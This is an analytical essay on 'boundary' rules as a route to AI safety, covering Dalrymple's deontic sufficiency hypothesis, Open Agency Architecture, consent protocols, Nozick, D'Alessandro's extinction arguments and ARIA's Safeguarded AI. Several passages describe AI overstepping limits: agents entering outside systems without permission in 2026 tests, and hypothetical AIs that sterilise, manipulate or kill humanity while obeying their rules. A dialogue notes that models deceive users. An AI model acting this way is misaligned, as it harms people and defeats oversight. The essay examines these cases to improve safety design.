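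Comparing an act with what would otherwise have happened can miss a violation when several agents act at once. Dalrymple notes that pouring more concrete around somebody who is already effectively imprisoned creates no additional prediction error. Now suppose two builders each pour a layer of concrete around a woman's house at the same moment, and either layer would be enough to trap her. If either builder had stayed at home, she would still have been trapped, so by this test neither act alone pierced her boundary. The natural repair is to assess the two acts together, but that requires a rule for which acts belong together. This would matter for AI systems that run as many copies.

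The commenter asked whether Dalrymple's verdict on the withheld cure still held if the disease was about to violate the patient's boundary and the cure would prevent it. It would for an agent under a side constraint like Nozick's, because such a constraint only requires the agent not to cross boundaries itself. An AI whose job was to defend people's boundaries would also be responsible for preventing other crossings, but even that job would not cover every disease. Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes an explanation of Dalrymple's plan, according to which boundary conditions could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics but probably not of cancer. Cancer develops inside the Markov blanket, and intervening there would conflict with preserving the boundary.

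Dalrymple himself calls persuasion a weak point of the concept. An advertisement enters through the eyes, as ordinary experience does, and a model of typical human behaviour already includes the ways advertisements sway people. Only an unprecedented stimulus would make the bounded model fail, although Dalrymple thinks the familiar patterns in advertising are already "pretty bad". If normal influence is the standard, manipulation that has become normal does not count as a violation. The standard may also drift. If AI systems made persuasion a little stronger every year, and designers kept updating their model of a typical person, no year's advertisements would count as a violation.

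Dalrymple suggested two additions. The first would forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Isolated AI systems of about human ability would inspect each action the stronger system proposed and reject any they could interpret as a meaningful message. The commenter thought this ban was "probably not on the table", because countries already use such systems as weapons in economic competition and advertisers profit from violations. A ban would also end the conversations that most people use AI for. The second addition is a criterion for deception from a writer called Mariven, which would require designers to model people's mental states as beliefs about the world. Dalrymple admits that this model is not entirely accurate.

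### Narrow boundaries and wide ones

A later commenter in the same thread suspected that examples like these would defeat any definition of a membrane. The argument runs as follows:

1. A precise definition must place the boundary either close around the person or far enough out to include the things her life depends on.
2. If the boundary is narrow, an attacker can torture or destroy her by acting on what lies outside it.
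3. If the boundary is wide, it overlaps with other people's, and they have to cross it all the time in ordinary life.
4. To separate the harmless crossings from the wrongs, somebody then has to ask what each person has agreed to, or may be presumed to have agreed to.
5. Consent therefore does all the work, and the boundary does none.

To illustrate the third step, the commenter imagined someone who claims her "entire state" as her membrane, and later had to explain that this meant a US state. The commenter concluded that no reasonably precise definition could both be useful and come close to guaranteeing safety.

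One participant fairly replied that this was a claim about all possible definitions, and that the commenter had not proved it. A later comment offered a similar conjecture, which nobody in the thread proved either. It concerns rules that describe the state of a membrane and never mention what is inside. The conjecture is that a rule chosen at random from these, with simpler rules more likely, will almost certainly either let an adversary damage the inside or be so strict that the rule itself causes damage, where "damage" means a change that the being inside would disprefer. If the conjecture is true, it counts against Critch's plan of putting boundaries before preferences, because a rule that protected people well would have to refer to their preferences somewhere.

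Others tried to make wide boundaries workable. Benjamin Sturgeon observed that an attacker can harm a person by isolating her or killing her family, and suggested that a membrane might have several dimensions, some of which cover the things she cares about and the things that affect her survival. The difficulty is measuring these dimensions and working out how others can help her without disturbing them. Another proposal gives the family a membrane of its own, in addition to each member's, so that the killer breaks several at once. An AI would have to weigh many overlapping membranes, giving most of the weight to individual humans. This avoids stretching one person's boundary over other people, but choosing the weights then requires moral judgement.

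However, the fifth step of the dilemma is hasty, because a boundary can settle whose consent counts even if people cross it constantly. A visitor who sees a garden fence knows whom to ask for permission to enter, even if he doesn't know whether he is welcome. Much of the law on property and medical treatment uses boundaries this way. This objection does not refute the earlier steps. If a boundary is wide enough to protect people's livelihoods, someone must still decide who has the say over a river that two villages fish, and the villages' need for fish does not settle that.

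### Steve

In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Thomas Cederborg described a way to hurt a person without leaving any trace inside his boundary. Bob knows Steve well and wants to hurt him, so he creates minds that Steve would care about, makes them suffer, and never tells him. Nothing that Steve does or experiences changes, so predictions about him are as good as before. Bob doesn't need to spy on Steve, because he can work from memories from before the AI began enforcing boundaries. Cederborg adds that an AI could examine Bob's memories and design the minds for Bob.

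Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this hurts Steve at all. Some hold that nothing can be bad for a person unless it affects his experience. Others hold that a man whose friends secretly despise him has a worse life even if he never finds out. Cederborg assumes the second kind of view. One could also reply that the main victims are the created minds. If they can suffer, they have boundaries too, and a rule that covered every sentient being would already forbid Bob to torture them.

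That reply may deal with Bob, and Cederborg accepts that designers could patch this hole. He worries more about a clever AI that wants to hurt Steve. Such an AI could think of attacks that no human would, so fixing every hole that humans can find would give Steve little protection. Cederborg compares this approach to locking an AI in a box after sealing the exits that humans have noticed. Making the AI sincerely unwilling to pierce Steve's membrane would not help, since the AI could hurt him and leave the membrane intact.

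Cederborg concludes that protection has to start earlier, by preventing the AI from wanting to hurt Steve. He considers an autonomous AI that takes its goals from billions of people and applies the same rules to each of them. He argues that, with such an AI, Steve's membrane must include the point at which the AI adopts preferences about Steve, and Steve must have meaningful influence over which ones it adopts. An AI that combined everyone's wishes would give him almost no influence, and a small group of fanatics might determine what it wanted to do to him.

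Everybody could have this protection at once because it gives each person influence only over preferences about themselves. If Steve's boundary covered everything he cared about, including the treatment of a historical monument, it would conflict with the boundary of anyone else who cared about the same monument. But the AI may still treat the monument in a way that Steve finds unacceptable, so Cederborg describes the feature as necessary but far from sufficient. In practice, it lets designers reject any definition that clearly lacks it.

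It is not obvious which preferences are about Steve. An AI that wanted to cool the planet by blocking sunlight might kill him without having any preference that refers to him. A preference that Steve and his sister reconcile is about both of them, and they may disagree about it, so conflicts between people's protections could return on a smaller scale. Cederborg's requirement also applies to what the AI wants, whereas the original proposal concerned only which boundaries the AI may cross. Designers who accepted the requirement would therefore have to specify at least part of the AI's values after all.

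### Opening a boundary

A surgeon who removes a tumour cuts through the patient's skin, and the anaesthetic affects her brain without passing through her senses. Measured by infiltration or prediction error, the operation is a serious boundary crossing. Dalrymple uses this example in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* to explain why a rule against crossings would need boundary protocols, procedures that make a crossing permissible. Without them, an overzealous AI protector would stop the operation, and the patient and surgeon could do nothing about it.

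In Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Alex and Bailey are paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, and Alex opens its boundary to exchange DNA with Bailey. If Alex does this in a way that lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating, and Bailey opens up in response, then DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it, because the crossing followed Bailey's own decision rule. This standard does not require language or any knowledge of what a paramecium wants. An observer who could predict Bailey's behaviour well enough could check whether Bailey's own process had produced the opening.

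Critch also requires that the decision rule be able to continue operating, which distinguishes a virus that a cell lets in from nutrients. Both enter under the cell's rule, but the virus may then stop that rule from operating. So for a crossing not to be a violation, the system's own decision process would have to allow it and survive it.

With people, these conditions can be both too strict and too lax. A patient who chooses euthanasia uses a working decision process to end that process, so the second condition would forbid the doctor to help, however settled the choice. A widow who hands her savings to a swindler also decides for herself, and she still does once she is poor, so the swindle meets both conditions.

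Consent is also not the only thing that separates permissible crossings from wrongs. A reader of Lakin's compilation offered surgery as a counterexample to any simple rule against crossing boundaries. Lakin replied that there is no conflict if the patient has consented, but added that consent does not always cancel a violation. The reader also cited killing Hitler in 1940, which most people would defend although Hitler would not have consented. Lakin wondered whether the theory would need to minimise the total number of violations, and disliked how close this would bring it to utilitarianism. A rights theorist can instead hold that an aggressor loses protection to the extent necessary to stop him. The rule can then remain a side constraint, but an AI applying it must know who crossed a boundary first, and therefore where the boundaries lay before the fighting began.

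### What a boundary protocol would have to specify

Dalrymple thinks Critch's boundary protocols, if they work out, would be strictly better than his own approach, but he does not see how to fill in the mathematics. The closest thing to a written protocol in Critch's essay is the Belmont Report of 1979, which sets out American ethical principles for research on human subjects. Critch treats science as a highly intelligent non-human institution and admires the report as a direct account of how such an institution should treat people. The report requires that subjects receive enough information, understand it and agree voluntarily.

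Even for a routine operation, a protocol has to settle a good deal:

- who can open the boundary, which for an adult patient normally means the patient and not her husband or the hospital;
- what counts as opening it, such as a signature, a nod or a failure to object;
- how far the permission extends, since agreeing to the removal of a tumour is not agreeing to the loss of a healthy kidney;
- whether she can withdraw it, including halfway through, when stopping might kill her;
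- what she has to know and understand beforehand;
- which threats, lies or other pressures make her agreement void;
- who decides if she is unable to.

Duncan Sabien's essay *Benign Boundary Violations* (2022) argues that something is lost when everyone must ask first and treat silence as refusal. He distinguishes a person's own limits from the limits that society sets, which he thinks protect roughly all but the most sensitive tenth of people. Most people's own limits are therefore looser than society's, and an act that crosses only society's limits can be welcome. Sabien enjoyed it when his fiancé pushed him, fully dressed, into a swimming pool after checking that he had no phone or wallet on him. If a friend stops to ask permission before a hug, the other person has to decide whether to accept it instead of simply receiving it, and the friend seems less sure of the friendship. Sabien accepts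 that this loss may be worth it, and he expects that some abusers would use the idea as an excuse.

He also insists that only the recipient can say whether a crossing was benign, so nobody can be certain beforehand. The friend takes a risk that their relationship can survive. An AI dealing with millions of strangers has no such relationship, so it should probably ask first. But an AI that made people ask each other first would face the problem of the overzealous protector again, because it would have to stop the push into the pool.

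If agreement makes a crossing permissible, an AI that aims to cross a boundary has an incentive to manipulate people into agreeing. The protocol therefore has to treat some ways of obtaining agreement as violations in themselves. It cannot identify them by asking whether the person consented to the persuasion, because that consent may also result from manipulation. It also cannot rely on the prediction-error test, which is weakest on persuasion.

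Designers could instead ask what the person would have decided with full information and no pressure. But the AI would then need a detailed model of her preferences, and boundaries were attractive largely because they don't require one. Designers could also ban particular methods, such as lies and threats, or require a waiting period and independent advice. Human institutions use these safeguards, and they require no theory of what is good for her. But they work best when the persuader is not much cleverer than the people who wrote the rules.

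Some beings, such as babies and unconscious car crash victims, cannot consent to an injection. Evan Miyazono, the reader who asked about euthanasia, also asked when a foetus or baby gets a boundary of its own, but answering that would not make a baby able to consent. The Belmont Report allows a third party to decide for people who cannot, preferably the person most likely to understand their situation and act in their best interest. This works tolerably well in hospitals, but it relies on an idea of what is best for them. A doctor who asks what the crash victim would have wanted is relying on an estimate of the victim's preferences.

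Critch's paramecium standard looks more promising here because it requires only behaviour. But a dog that struggles against a vaccination is not opening its boundary. If the dog's decision process determines whether the crossing is allowed, the vet must not vaccinate it, and the same would be true of a screaming child. Most people would vaccinate both because they think it is good for the dog and the child. A protocol that allowed this would need some account of what is good for those who cannot speak for themselves.

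### Crossing first and paying afterwards

Nozick held that voluntary consent makes it permissible to cross a person's boundary. He also asked why crossings without consent should be forbidden if compensation leaves the victim no worse off, by her own preferences, than if nobody had crossed.

Nozick's first objection to a rule that permits any compensated crossing is that it gives the whole benefit of the exchange to the person who crosses, and he saw no reason why it should. Suppose a man wants to run a cable across a neighbour's garden. The cable is worth £1,000 to him, and the disturbance would cost her £100. If he must ask first, they might settle on a price of £500. If he may dig first and compensate her later, he owes her only £100 and keeps the remaining £900.

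His second answer is that people fear some acts even when they expect compensation, and he thought this justified banning those acts. If anybody could break anybody else's arm for a set fee, people would live in dread of it, even if they were confident of receiving the money. Many of them would never be attacked, so nobody would owe them anything for the dread. Compensation also cannot help a murder victim. Nozick further objected that a general permission to cross boundaries and pay compensation would use people as means, and that people would be harmed by knowing that others could upset their plans at any time.

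Nozick allowed for exceptions where nobody would fear the practice and asking beforehand is impossible or extremely expensive, perhaps because nobody can tell in advance whom an act will affect. An AI able to contact everyone concerned within seconds would have this excuse less often than a person. If it were also very rich, a general permission to cross boundaries and pay compensation would let it do almost anything to almost anyone, for payments that left them no better off than before.

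The argument from fear is awkward for a theory of rights because it bases the prohibition on breaking arms partly on the anxiety the practice would cause other people. That part of the argument would not apply if a community were unusually calm, or if an AI crossed people's boundaries so discreetly that nobody worried. The objection to using people as means would still apply, because it does not depend on how anyone feels.

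### Acts that only risk a crossing

Many acts only risk crossing a boundary. A driver may hit a pedestrian, and fumes from a factory may make a neighbour ill. Forbidding all such acts would forbid nearly everything, but permitting them all would allow people to play Russian roulette on strangers. Nozick doubted that the natural-rights tradition had a principled way to decide which of these acts to forbid.

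A fixed limit on probability is not enough. Suppose the limit is a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing any given person, and a pipeline puts each of a million people at an independent risk of 1 in a million. The pipeline is well within the limit for each person, yet the chance that it kills at least one is about 63%. A company could also get around the limit by splitting a project that carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 into twenty acts that carry about 1 in 200,000 each, all of them permissible.

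Nozick discussed forbidding a risky act, permitting it if the person responsible compensates those it actually harms, and requiring compensation for everyone exposed to the risk. He also thought that people who ban a risky activity for their own safety owe something to those the ban disadvantages, such as a person with epilepsy who may not drive. Because banning all pollution would exclude too much, he proposed permitting polluting activities whose benefits exceed their costs, including the cost of the pollution. The test would be whether those who benefit could pay enough to compensate those who suffer.

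The philosopher Peter Railton objected in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985) that theories of this kind cannot handle pollution and risk on their own terms. Under a strict right against uninvited crossings, every chimney and car exhaust violates the rights of people downwind. To avoid this result, the theory needs a standard for deciding which crossings to permit. The usual standard weighs benefits to some people against harms to others, which is the kind of trade that side constraints are meant to rule out. Nozick's own test for pollution seems to support Railton's objection. A defender can reply that rights are there to let people lead their own lives, so they can't be so strict that nobody may light a stove. This is a good reason to have a threshold, but it doesn't determine where the threshold should be.

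Boundary rules for AI have the same problem. In the comments on the dialogue with Dalrymple, Miyazono asked how much of a toxin one person may put into another before it counts as a violation, and mentioned the carbon dioxide in a person's breath and small or large amounts of alcohol. Dalrymple's operating conditions offer a threshold that Nozick lacked, one that comes from the system itself and does not require weighing one person's gain against another's loss. A living body can absorb and regulate small doses of many substances, and a physiologist can measure the point at which it no longer can. Below that point, the bounded model would still predict well.

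It works less well for probabilities, because a small chance of being shot is not the same as a small injury. It also doesn't handle accumulation. A commenter in the discussion of Lakin's post imagined a billion AI systems that each release a little toxic gas and together make the planet uninhabitable. Each system could show that its own contribution left everybody within operating conditions. To forbid the outcome, the rule would have to limit the total and divide it among the systems, and facts about people's bodies don't determine how large each share should be.

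## Safety by prohibition: whether boundary rules are enough to prevent catastrophe

An AI could obtain consent for every boundary crossing, keep every risk below an agreed threshold, and still leave people without food or water. Dalrymple does not claim that respecting boundaries would be enough by itself. His deontic sufficiency hypothesis concerns a somewhat longer list of requirements, in which boundaries would provide most of the protection.

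### Three conditions on one list

"Deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions. Dalrymple stated the hypothesis in terms of a world model, which is a formal description of the world that a computer can use to make predictions, and of trajectories, the courses that events might take in the model over a limited time. The hypothesis is that there is a set of features, each of which gives every trajectory a score of 0 or less, that meets three conditions:

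1. People can understand the features.
2. People can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable if every score is near 0.
3. Technology within scientific reach can keep every score at 0 with high probability.

A feature might measure how badly anyone's boundary is violated, for example, with 0 for no violation and lower scores for worse ones.

Some of these conditions are easy to meet if the others don't matter. A rule that the AI must never act is understandable and feasible but not sufficient, because Dalrymple wants the AI to help end the period in which somebody else could build a system that destroys humanity. A complete theory of human values might be sufficient, but nobody could check it. The hypothesis is that one list can meet all three conditions. Dalrymple expects it to demand much less than everything humanity would endorse after long reflection, but more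 than an instruction not to kill everyone.

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Dalrymple proofread, gives his analogy for the second condition. Someone who knows nothing about music can be confident that it won't damage her hearing if the volume stays below 80 decibels. Hearing is a favourable case, because loud sound damages the ear in well-understood ways and music involves no search for new ones. A powerful AI looking for plans that score 0 might find one that does harm in a way no feature measures. A commenter on Dalrymple's plan similarly argued that whatever searches for a policy puts adversarial pressure on the theorem that is supposed to constrain it.

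How long the list has to work also matters. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple was optimistic about finding features that would ensure safety for a few weeks, until a better solution arrived. They warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. Yet Dalrymple's plan allowed the top-level AI to run for "some number of decades". Most slow disasters would not develop within a few weeks, but over thirty years people could forget how to run farms and power stations while every score stayed at 0, and the trajectory might end before the consequences appeared.

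The third condition is a problem when two features conflict, because no plan can then keep both at 0. Kolly and Segerie expect the features to conflict most of the time, which would force the parties to bargain over them. Prohibitions on the AI's own acts don't conflict in this way, because an AI that does nothing obeys all of them. The conflicts come from features that describe how the world should be, and the list needs some of those to protect people from anything besides the AI itself.

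### Checking a plan before anyone runs it

The Open Agency Architecture was Dalrymple's plan for putting such a list to use. The name refers to an agency in the sense of an organisation, made up of many people and specialised AI services, as opposed to a single AI agent. It would work roughly as follows:

1. AI services draft the world model from scientific data, and human experts review it.
2. Other services help people write their prohibitions and wishes in the model's formal language. They also search for trajectories that satisfy everything written so far but that people would hate.
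3. A learning program practises inside the model until it finds a good policy, which is a rule for choosing actions.
4. A checker tries to prove limits on how badly the policy could score. Other AI systems may help it find a proof faster, but they cannot make an invalid proof pass.
5. A bargaining program calculates what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and picks one that nobody could improve on without making somebody else worse off.
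6. The stakeholders decide whether to deploy it. The deployed policy then delegates tasks to narrow systems that shut down after a short time.

Because nobody knows exactly how the world works, the "model" is really a large set of models, and a plan has to pass in all of them. If *M* is the set, *ε* the worst violation that people will tolerate and *δ* the highest acceptable probability of anything worse, the checker has to prove for every feature *f* that

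P(f < −ε) ≤ δ for every P in M

Suppose the limit *δ* is 1%, and three models estimate the probability of a serious violation as 0.1%, 0.2% and 20%. An analyst who gave the models weights of 60%, 39% and 1% would get an average risk of about 0.34% and approve the plan. Dalrymple's checker would reject it because the third model's estimate is above the limit. This caution is useful when the modelers disagree and nobody can say how likely each model is to be right.

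The checker can't catch a danger that none of the models includes. If a new solvent damages the lungs and no model represents this, the checker will certify a plan that fills the air with the solvent. Kolly and Segerie were also unsure whether anyone could train a policy on a simulation of this size. The model would have to cover everything from quantum chemistry upwards, although Dalrymple thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

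The fifth step brings back preferences and the problem of comparing different people's utility scales. Kolly and Segerie ask whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, companies or future generations, and how much weight each would get. The boundary features restrict which plans enter the bargain, but they don't settle these questions. If the list is sufficient, a mistake about preferences leads to a disappointing plan rather than a lethal one. This is a real gain, but it depends entirely on the second condition.

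### What boundaries leave out

Dalrymple's boundary features would probably not prevent cancer, though they could count exposure to some of its causes, such as asbestos, tobacco smoke and certain viruses, as a boundary crossing. If a patient who already has a tumour asks for treatment, a boundary protocol would permit the AI to help her, but the features would not require it to or give it a reason to. This hardly matters for existential safety, since humanity has always lived with cancer.

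In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin suggests that designers would have to specify clean water, clean air and a few other goals separately from boundary rules, and Dalrymple agrees. Dalrymple's 2022 plan also mentions a "baseline minimum of good things", such as enough resources for everyone to maintain at least their previous standard of living. These additions require very different amounts of value judgement.

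| Added goal | What measurement can settle | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Breathable air | The concentrations of gases at which human bodies fail | How much lesser pollution to allow |
| Clean water | The doses at which contaminants cause illness | What risk is acceptable, and who drinks first in a drought |
| Previous standard of living | What people consumed at a given date | Which date to use, and whether existing inequalities should set the minimum |

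People with opposed values could agree on the first goal, since everyone needs air to breathe. The last goal would protect a landlord's income as well as a tenant's food, so anyone who thinks the present distribution of resources is unjust would object to guaranteeing it. A designer could instead have the AI guarantee only subsistence, which would be less contentious and probably enough for survival. The added goals therefore need not include all of human values, but they do require the AI to secure certain conditions rather than only refrain from interfering.

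Dalrymple ultimately aims for more than survival. In the same dialogue, he says he wants boundaries to help formalise injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation. He takes these three injunctions from *Concern, Respect, and Cooperation* by the philosopher Garrett Cullity.

The third is the hardest to connect with boundaries, and Lakin asked for an example. Dalrymple suggested that an AI could use boundaries to identify the humans in its world model, then define a cooperative game in which they count as players. The AI would treat them as players even if it could predict them so well that they seemed more like scripted video game characters. He added that he had not thought much about this. AI systems that never interfered with humans might still trade and make agreements only with one another, without needing humans' agreement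 for anything. Dalrymple's idea would address this danger, which non-interference ignores.

### Moral rules that permit extinction

D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI could follow respectable moral rules perfectly and still cause human extinction. He assumes that engineers can give an AI any principles they like, so his argument does not depend on faulty training. He criticizes deontology, the family of theories on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences, and examines its main forms.

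Moderate deontologists hold that the reasons against harming are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting, though not infinitely stronger. It is wrong to kill one person to save another, but it may be acceptable to kill one to save a million. D'Alessandro shows how this can lead to a prohibition on having children:

1. Creating a person causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
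2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is impermissible unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The expected benefits of a life to the person who lives it are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. Creating people is therefore impermissible.

An AI that accepted this might refuse to help with fertility treatment. But some deontologists think an agent should commit a smaller wrong now if that is the only way to stop itself from committing greater ones later. If the AI expects people to use it to settle other galaxies, and so to create 10²³ people or more, painlessly killing the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now would seem the lesser wrong. A more scrupulous AI might instead sterilise everyone, or persuade a small group of leaders to end human reproduction.

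A defender of boundary rules can reject the third premise, because the rules don't weigh harms against benefits. A person has no boundaries before she exists, so creating her crosses none, whereas killing or sterilising people crosses billions. A side constraint like Nozick's forbids those crossings regardless of what they would prevent later.

This is a good answer, but only for an AI under a side constraint. For an AI that minimises violations, every new person is another possible victim, and a world without people would have no violations. The AI could talk humanity out of having children without touching anyone, and that trajectory could score 0 on every boundary feature. Designers would need a separate feature for the survival of the species, or a much better account of manipulation than the prediction-error test provides.

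D'Alessandro also discusses an argument by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that such theories forbid almost any action. For example, delaying a train slightly alters when its passengers conceive children, and therefore which children they have, so whoever delays the train helps cause everything those children suffer. Dalrymple's plan has a version of this problem, because for an initial period it scores the effects of the AI's own actions on the features. If the plan scores effects on each person separately, the AI is partly to blame for every assault on anyone who would not otherwise have been born. If it compares only the total number of assaults, the problem mostly disappears, but the AI may then offset a violation of one person by preventing a violation of another, which a side constraint forbids.

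Under contractualism, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. D'Alessandro points out that this leaves the AI to judge which rejections are reasonable, so an AI that is certain procreation is wrong can dismiss human protests as irrational. Boundary rules handle this better, at least in Critch's version, because they depend on whether a person's own decision process opened the boundary, and her refusal therefore counts even if the AI thinks it foolish.

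Non-aggregative theories hold that a million deaths are no worse than one. One proposal is to choose whom to save by a lottery weighted by the number of people in each group. An AI using that lottery to choose between human extinction and the loss of half the population would choose extinction one time in three. Boundary rules can have the same flaw. In Dalrymple's sketch of August 2022, the AI's utility is the score of the worst-treated citizen. If killing someone scores −100, one murder gives a utility of −100, and so do ten million murders. Once one citizen had been murdered, the AI would have no reason to prevent the next killing. Adding up the violations would remove the problem, but somebody would then have to decide how many lesser harms, such as broken arms, are as bad as a death.

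Libertarian deontology, which centres on self-ownership and freedom from interference, is the closest to a boundary rule. D'Alessandro thinks it may avoid some of the earlier problems, since creating a person does not obviously use her as a means. He worries about a monopolist who acquires the whole supply of a vital resource and a hobbyist who makes deadly viruses in a garage. He also imagines an AI that buys up much of what civilisation needs and refuses to sell it at affordable prices.

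Defenders can partly answer the virus objection. Dalrymple's checker would evaluate the whole trajectory, so it could reject a plan to publish a virus recipe if the model predicted that somebody would use it. The monopolist objection is harder to answer, because every purchase is voluntary and Dalrymple himself judged that destroying a person's food sources is probably not a violation. Only the added goals would stop a monopolist AI, so they are as important to survival as the boundaries.

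D'Alessandro considers adding absolute safety rules to a moral theory and finds no easy way to do it. One difficulty is that a rule that only sorts acts into permitted and prohibited cannot rank the prohibited ones. If every available act is too risky to be permitted, the AI still needs to prefer a thousand deaths to extinction. Dalrymple's features vary by degree, so they can rank violations of the same kind, but ranking violations of different kinds requires weighting them against each other.

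The argument from procreation is much weaker against boundary rules than against the theories D'Alessandro was discussing. He is concerned with AI systems that take their purposes from morality, whereas a boundary rule only limits how an AI pursues the goals it already has. His argument still applies insofar as it holds that persuasion and purchase can be enough to destroy people, and that a rule against crossing boundaries permits both.

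### Limiting change instead of crossings

AI safety researchers had earlier tried to prevent unforeseen damage by penalising an AI's side effects. A well-known method is attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in 2020. The designer gives the AI a main task and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Before each action, the AI estimates how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal after acting and after doing nothing. It then subtracts a penalty for the difference:

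score = task reward − λ × average of |attainable after acting − attainable after doing nothing|

The number *λ* sets how cautious the AI is. Suppose *λ* is 1 and a robot can reach its target by two routes. The short route earns 6 but jams a crate permanently into a corner, which lowers what the robot could achieve on one auxiliary goal from 10 to 2 and leaves a second goal unaffected. The average change is 4, so the route scores 6 − 4 = 2. The long route earns 5 and lowers only the first goal, from 10 to 9. The average change is 0.5, so the route scores 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. The robot therefore takes the long route and leaves the crate alone, even though no one gave it a rule about crates.

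This method avoids the problems of finding boundaries in data because it does not need to locate any agents. But it measures only the AI's own prospects. Killing a hermit who has no effect on what the AI could achieve would incur almost no penalty. Levelling an uninhabited hill might incur a large one, even though nobody would be worse off. A boundary rule gives more sensible results in both cases.

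The penalty handles the monopolist better because it applies to gains in the AI's abilities as well as losses. An AI that bought up the world's grain would incur a large penalty for its new power even if every sale was voluntary. The two methods could therefore be combined. But Dalrymple wanted an AI that would build planetary-scale infrastructure and end the risk from other AI systems, and a penalty strong enough to stop a monopolist would probably stop that too.

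### Safeguarded AI and Dalrymple's change of mind

Dalrymple's plan became the basis of a British government programme, which he directed at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the budget as £59 million. Under its original 2024 thesis, the programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its supporters hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

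The programme has since moved away from that aim. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it had abandoned a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. He later became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. Her new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) moves £18 million to software tools that let many AI agents produce mathematically verified work. She also concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027.

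This work will test whether AI can check plans and programs on a large scale, but it won't test the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, because a specification for a power-grid controller covers only one system with known ways of failing. Ammann wants the people affected to deliberate about which risks are acceptable, so the programme does not rely on boundaries to settle questions of value.

Dalrymple now relies less on prohibitions. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even without further progress on alignment. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue with a writer called Vals, he still considers that risk unacceptable, but he thinks language models have learned enough about human values from human writing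 that their further development is more likely than not to go well. He also calls optimising any single measure of the world "the root of all evil", a criticism that seems to apply to his own utility function of August 2022.

His new view makes the hypothesis less important without refuting it. If models acquire good values from ordinary training, the list of prohibitions becomes a second line of defence.

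However, the evidence for the new view is thin. In *Is there a natural abstraction of good?*, a dialogue with Gabriel Alfour, Dalrymple says his confidence returned over the previous year because of his conversations with language models about the subject. Alfour replies that the same models regularly lie to him, and that a convincing moral conversation is a poor guide to what a model would do with power. Dalrymple agrees that models often deceive their users, and would not trust them in critical systems without formal verification.

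Later in the year, AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission during tests, which supported Alfour's caution. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the behaviour of the company's own models in such cases to be misaligned. This suggests that current models do not reliably respect even clear digital boundaries.

Such boundaries can be protected without trusting the AI's restraint. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating the new tools was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. A firewall is suited to formal verification because engineers can specify exactly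 what it should let through. Nobody has written such a specification for a human body, let alone for a mind that is open to persuasion.

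## Autonomy: having choices, as distinct from being left alone

A firewall can keep an AI out of a power station, but it doesn't prevent the engineers from forgetting how to run the station. The critic who responded to Lakin's compilation imagined this kind of loss, with an AI that runs the whole economy until people no longer can, and then stops.

Lakin's reply, that breaking a promise of support would be theft, doesn't cover an AI that promised nothing and simply did every job more cheaply than people could. It also dates the loss too late. People lost control of their lives once nobody could run a farm or a power station without the AI, perhaps decades before it stopped. Had it carried on for ever, they would have lived comfortably, but with no say in whether it did. (Philosophers who value non-domination would object to that dependence even if the AI never exploited it.)

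These people lost their autonomy, the ability to make and carry out their own decisions. Non-interference requires only that others stay outside their boundaries.

Interference can also increase autonomy. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that controls four doors around a person but doesn't know where she wants to go. One door is too small for her and two others lead to the same place, so the robot opens two doors that lead to different places. If this happened in her own house, and she had shut those doors herself, the robot would have interfered with her home without asking, but she would be able to reach more of it.

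A rule against crossing boundaries permits the withdrawal and may forbid opening the doors. A defender of the rule can fairly reply that the woman may have wanted the doors shut, and that deciding who opens them is part of her autonomy too. But that reply doesn't address the people who depended on the AI.

### Measuring choice in bits

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of how much an agent can affect its situation, which they called empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry into its future situation:

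Empowerment(s) = max I( A ; S′ | s )

Here *s* is the present situation, *A* is a sequence of actions over some chosen period, and *S′* is the situation at the end of that period. *I* is mutual information, as in Critch's formulas. The maximum is over every way the agent could choose its actions, including ways it never would.

Suppose a woman in a hallway can walk into any of four rooms, and an observer can tell the rooms apart. Her choice determines which of four situations results, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If somebody locks two of the rooms, her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A second door into one of the open rooms adds nothing. If a robot carries her to the library whatever she does, her empowerment is 0, even if she wanted to go to the library.

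Empowerment also depends on how reliably her actions have the intended effect. If she can choose between two rooms, but a faulty lift takes her to the wrong one 25% of the time, her empowerment is about 0.19 bits. The calculation is the same as for the leaking coin in the infiltration example, but infiltration measures influence that leaks into a person, while empowerment measures the influence she has through her actions. A prisoner in a quiet cell can therefore have almost no empowerment despite having no infiltration.

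### Training machines to leave people with choices

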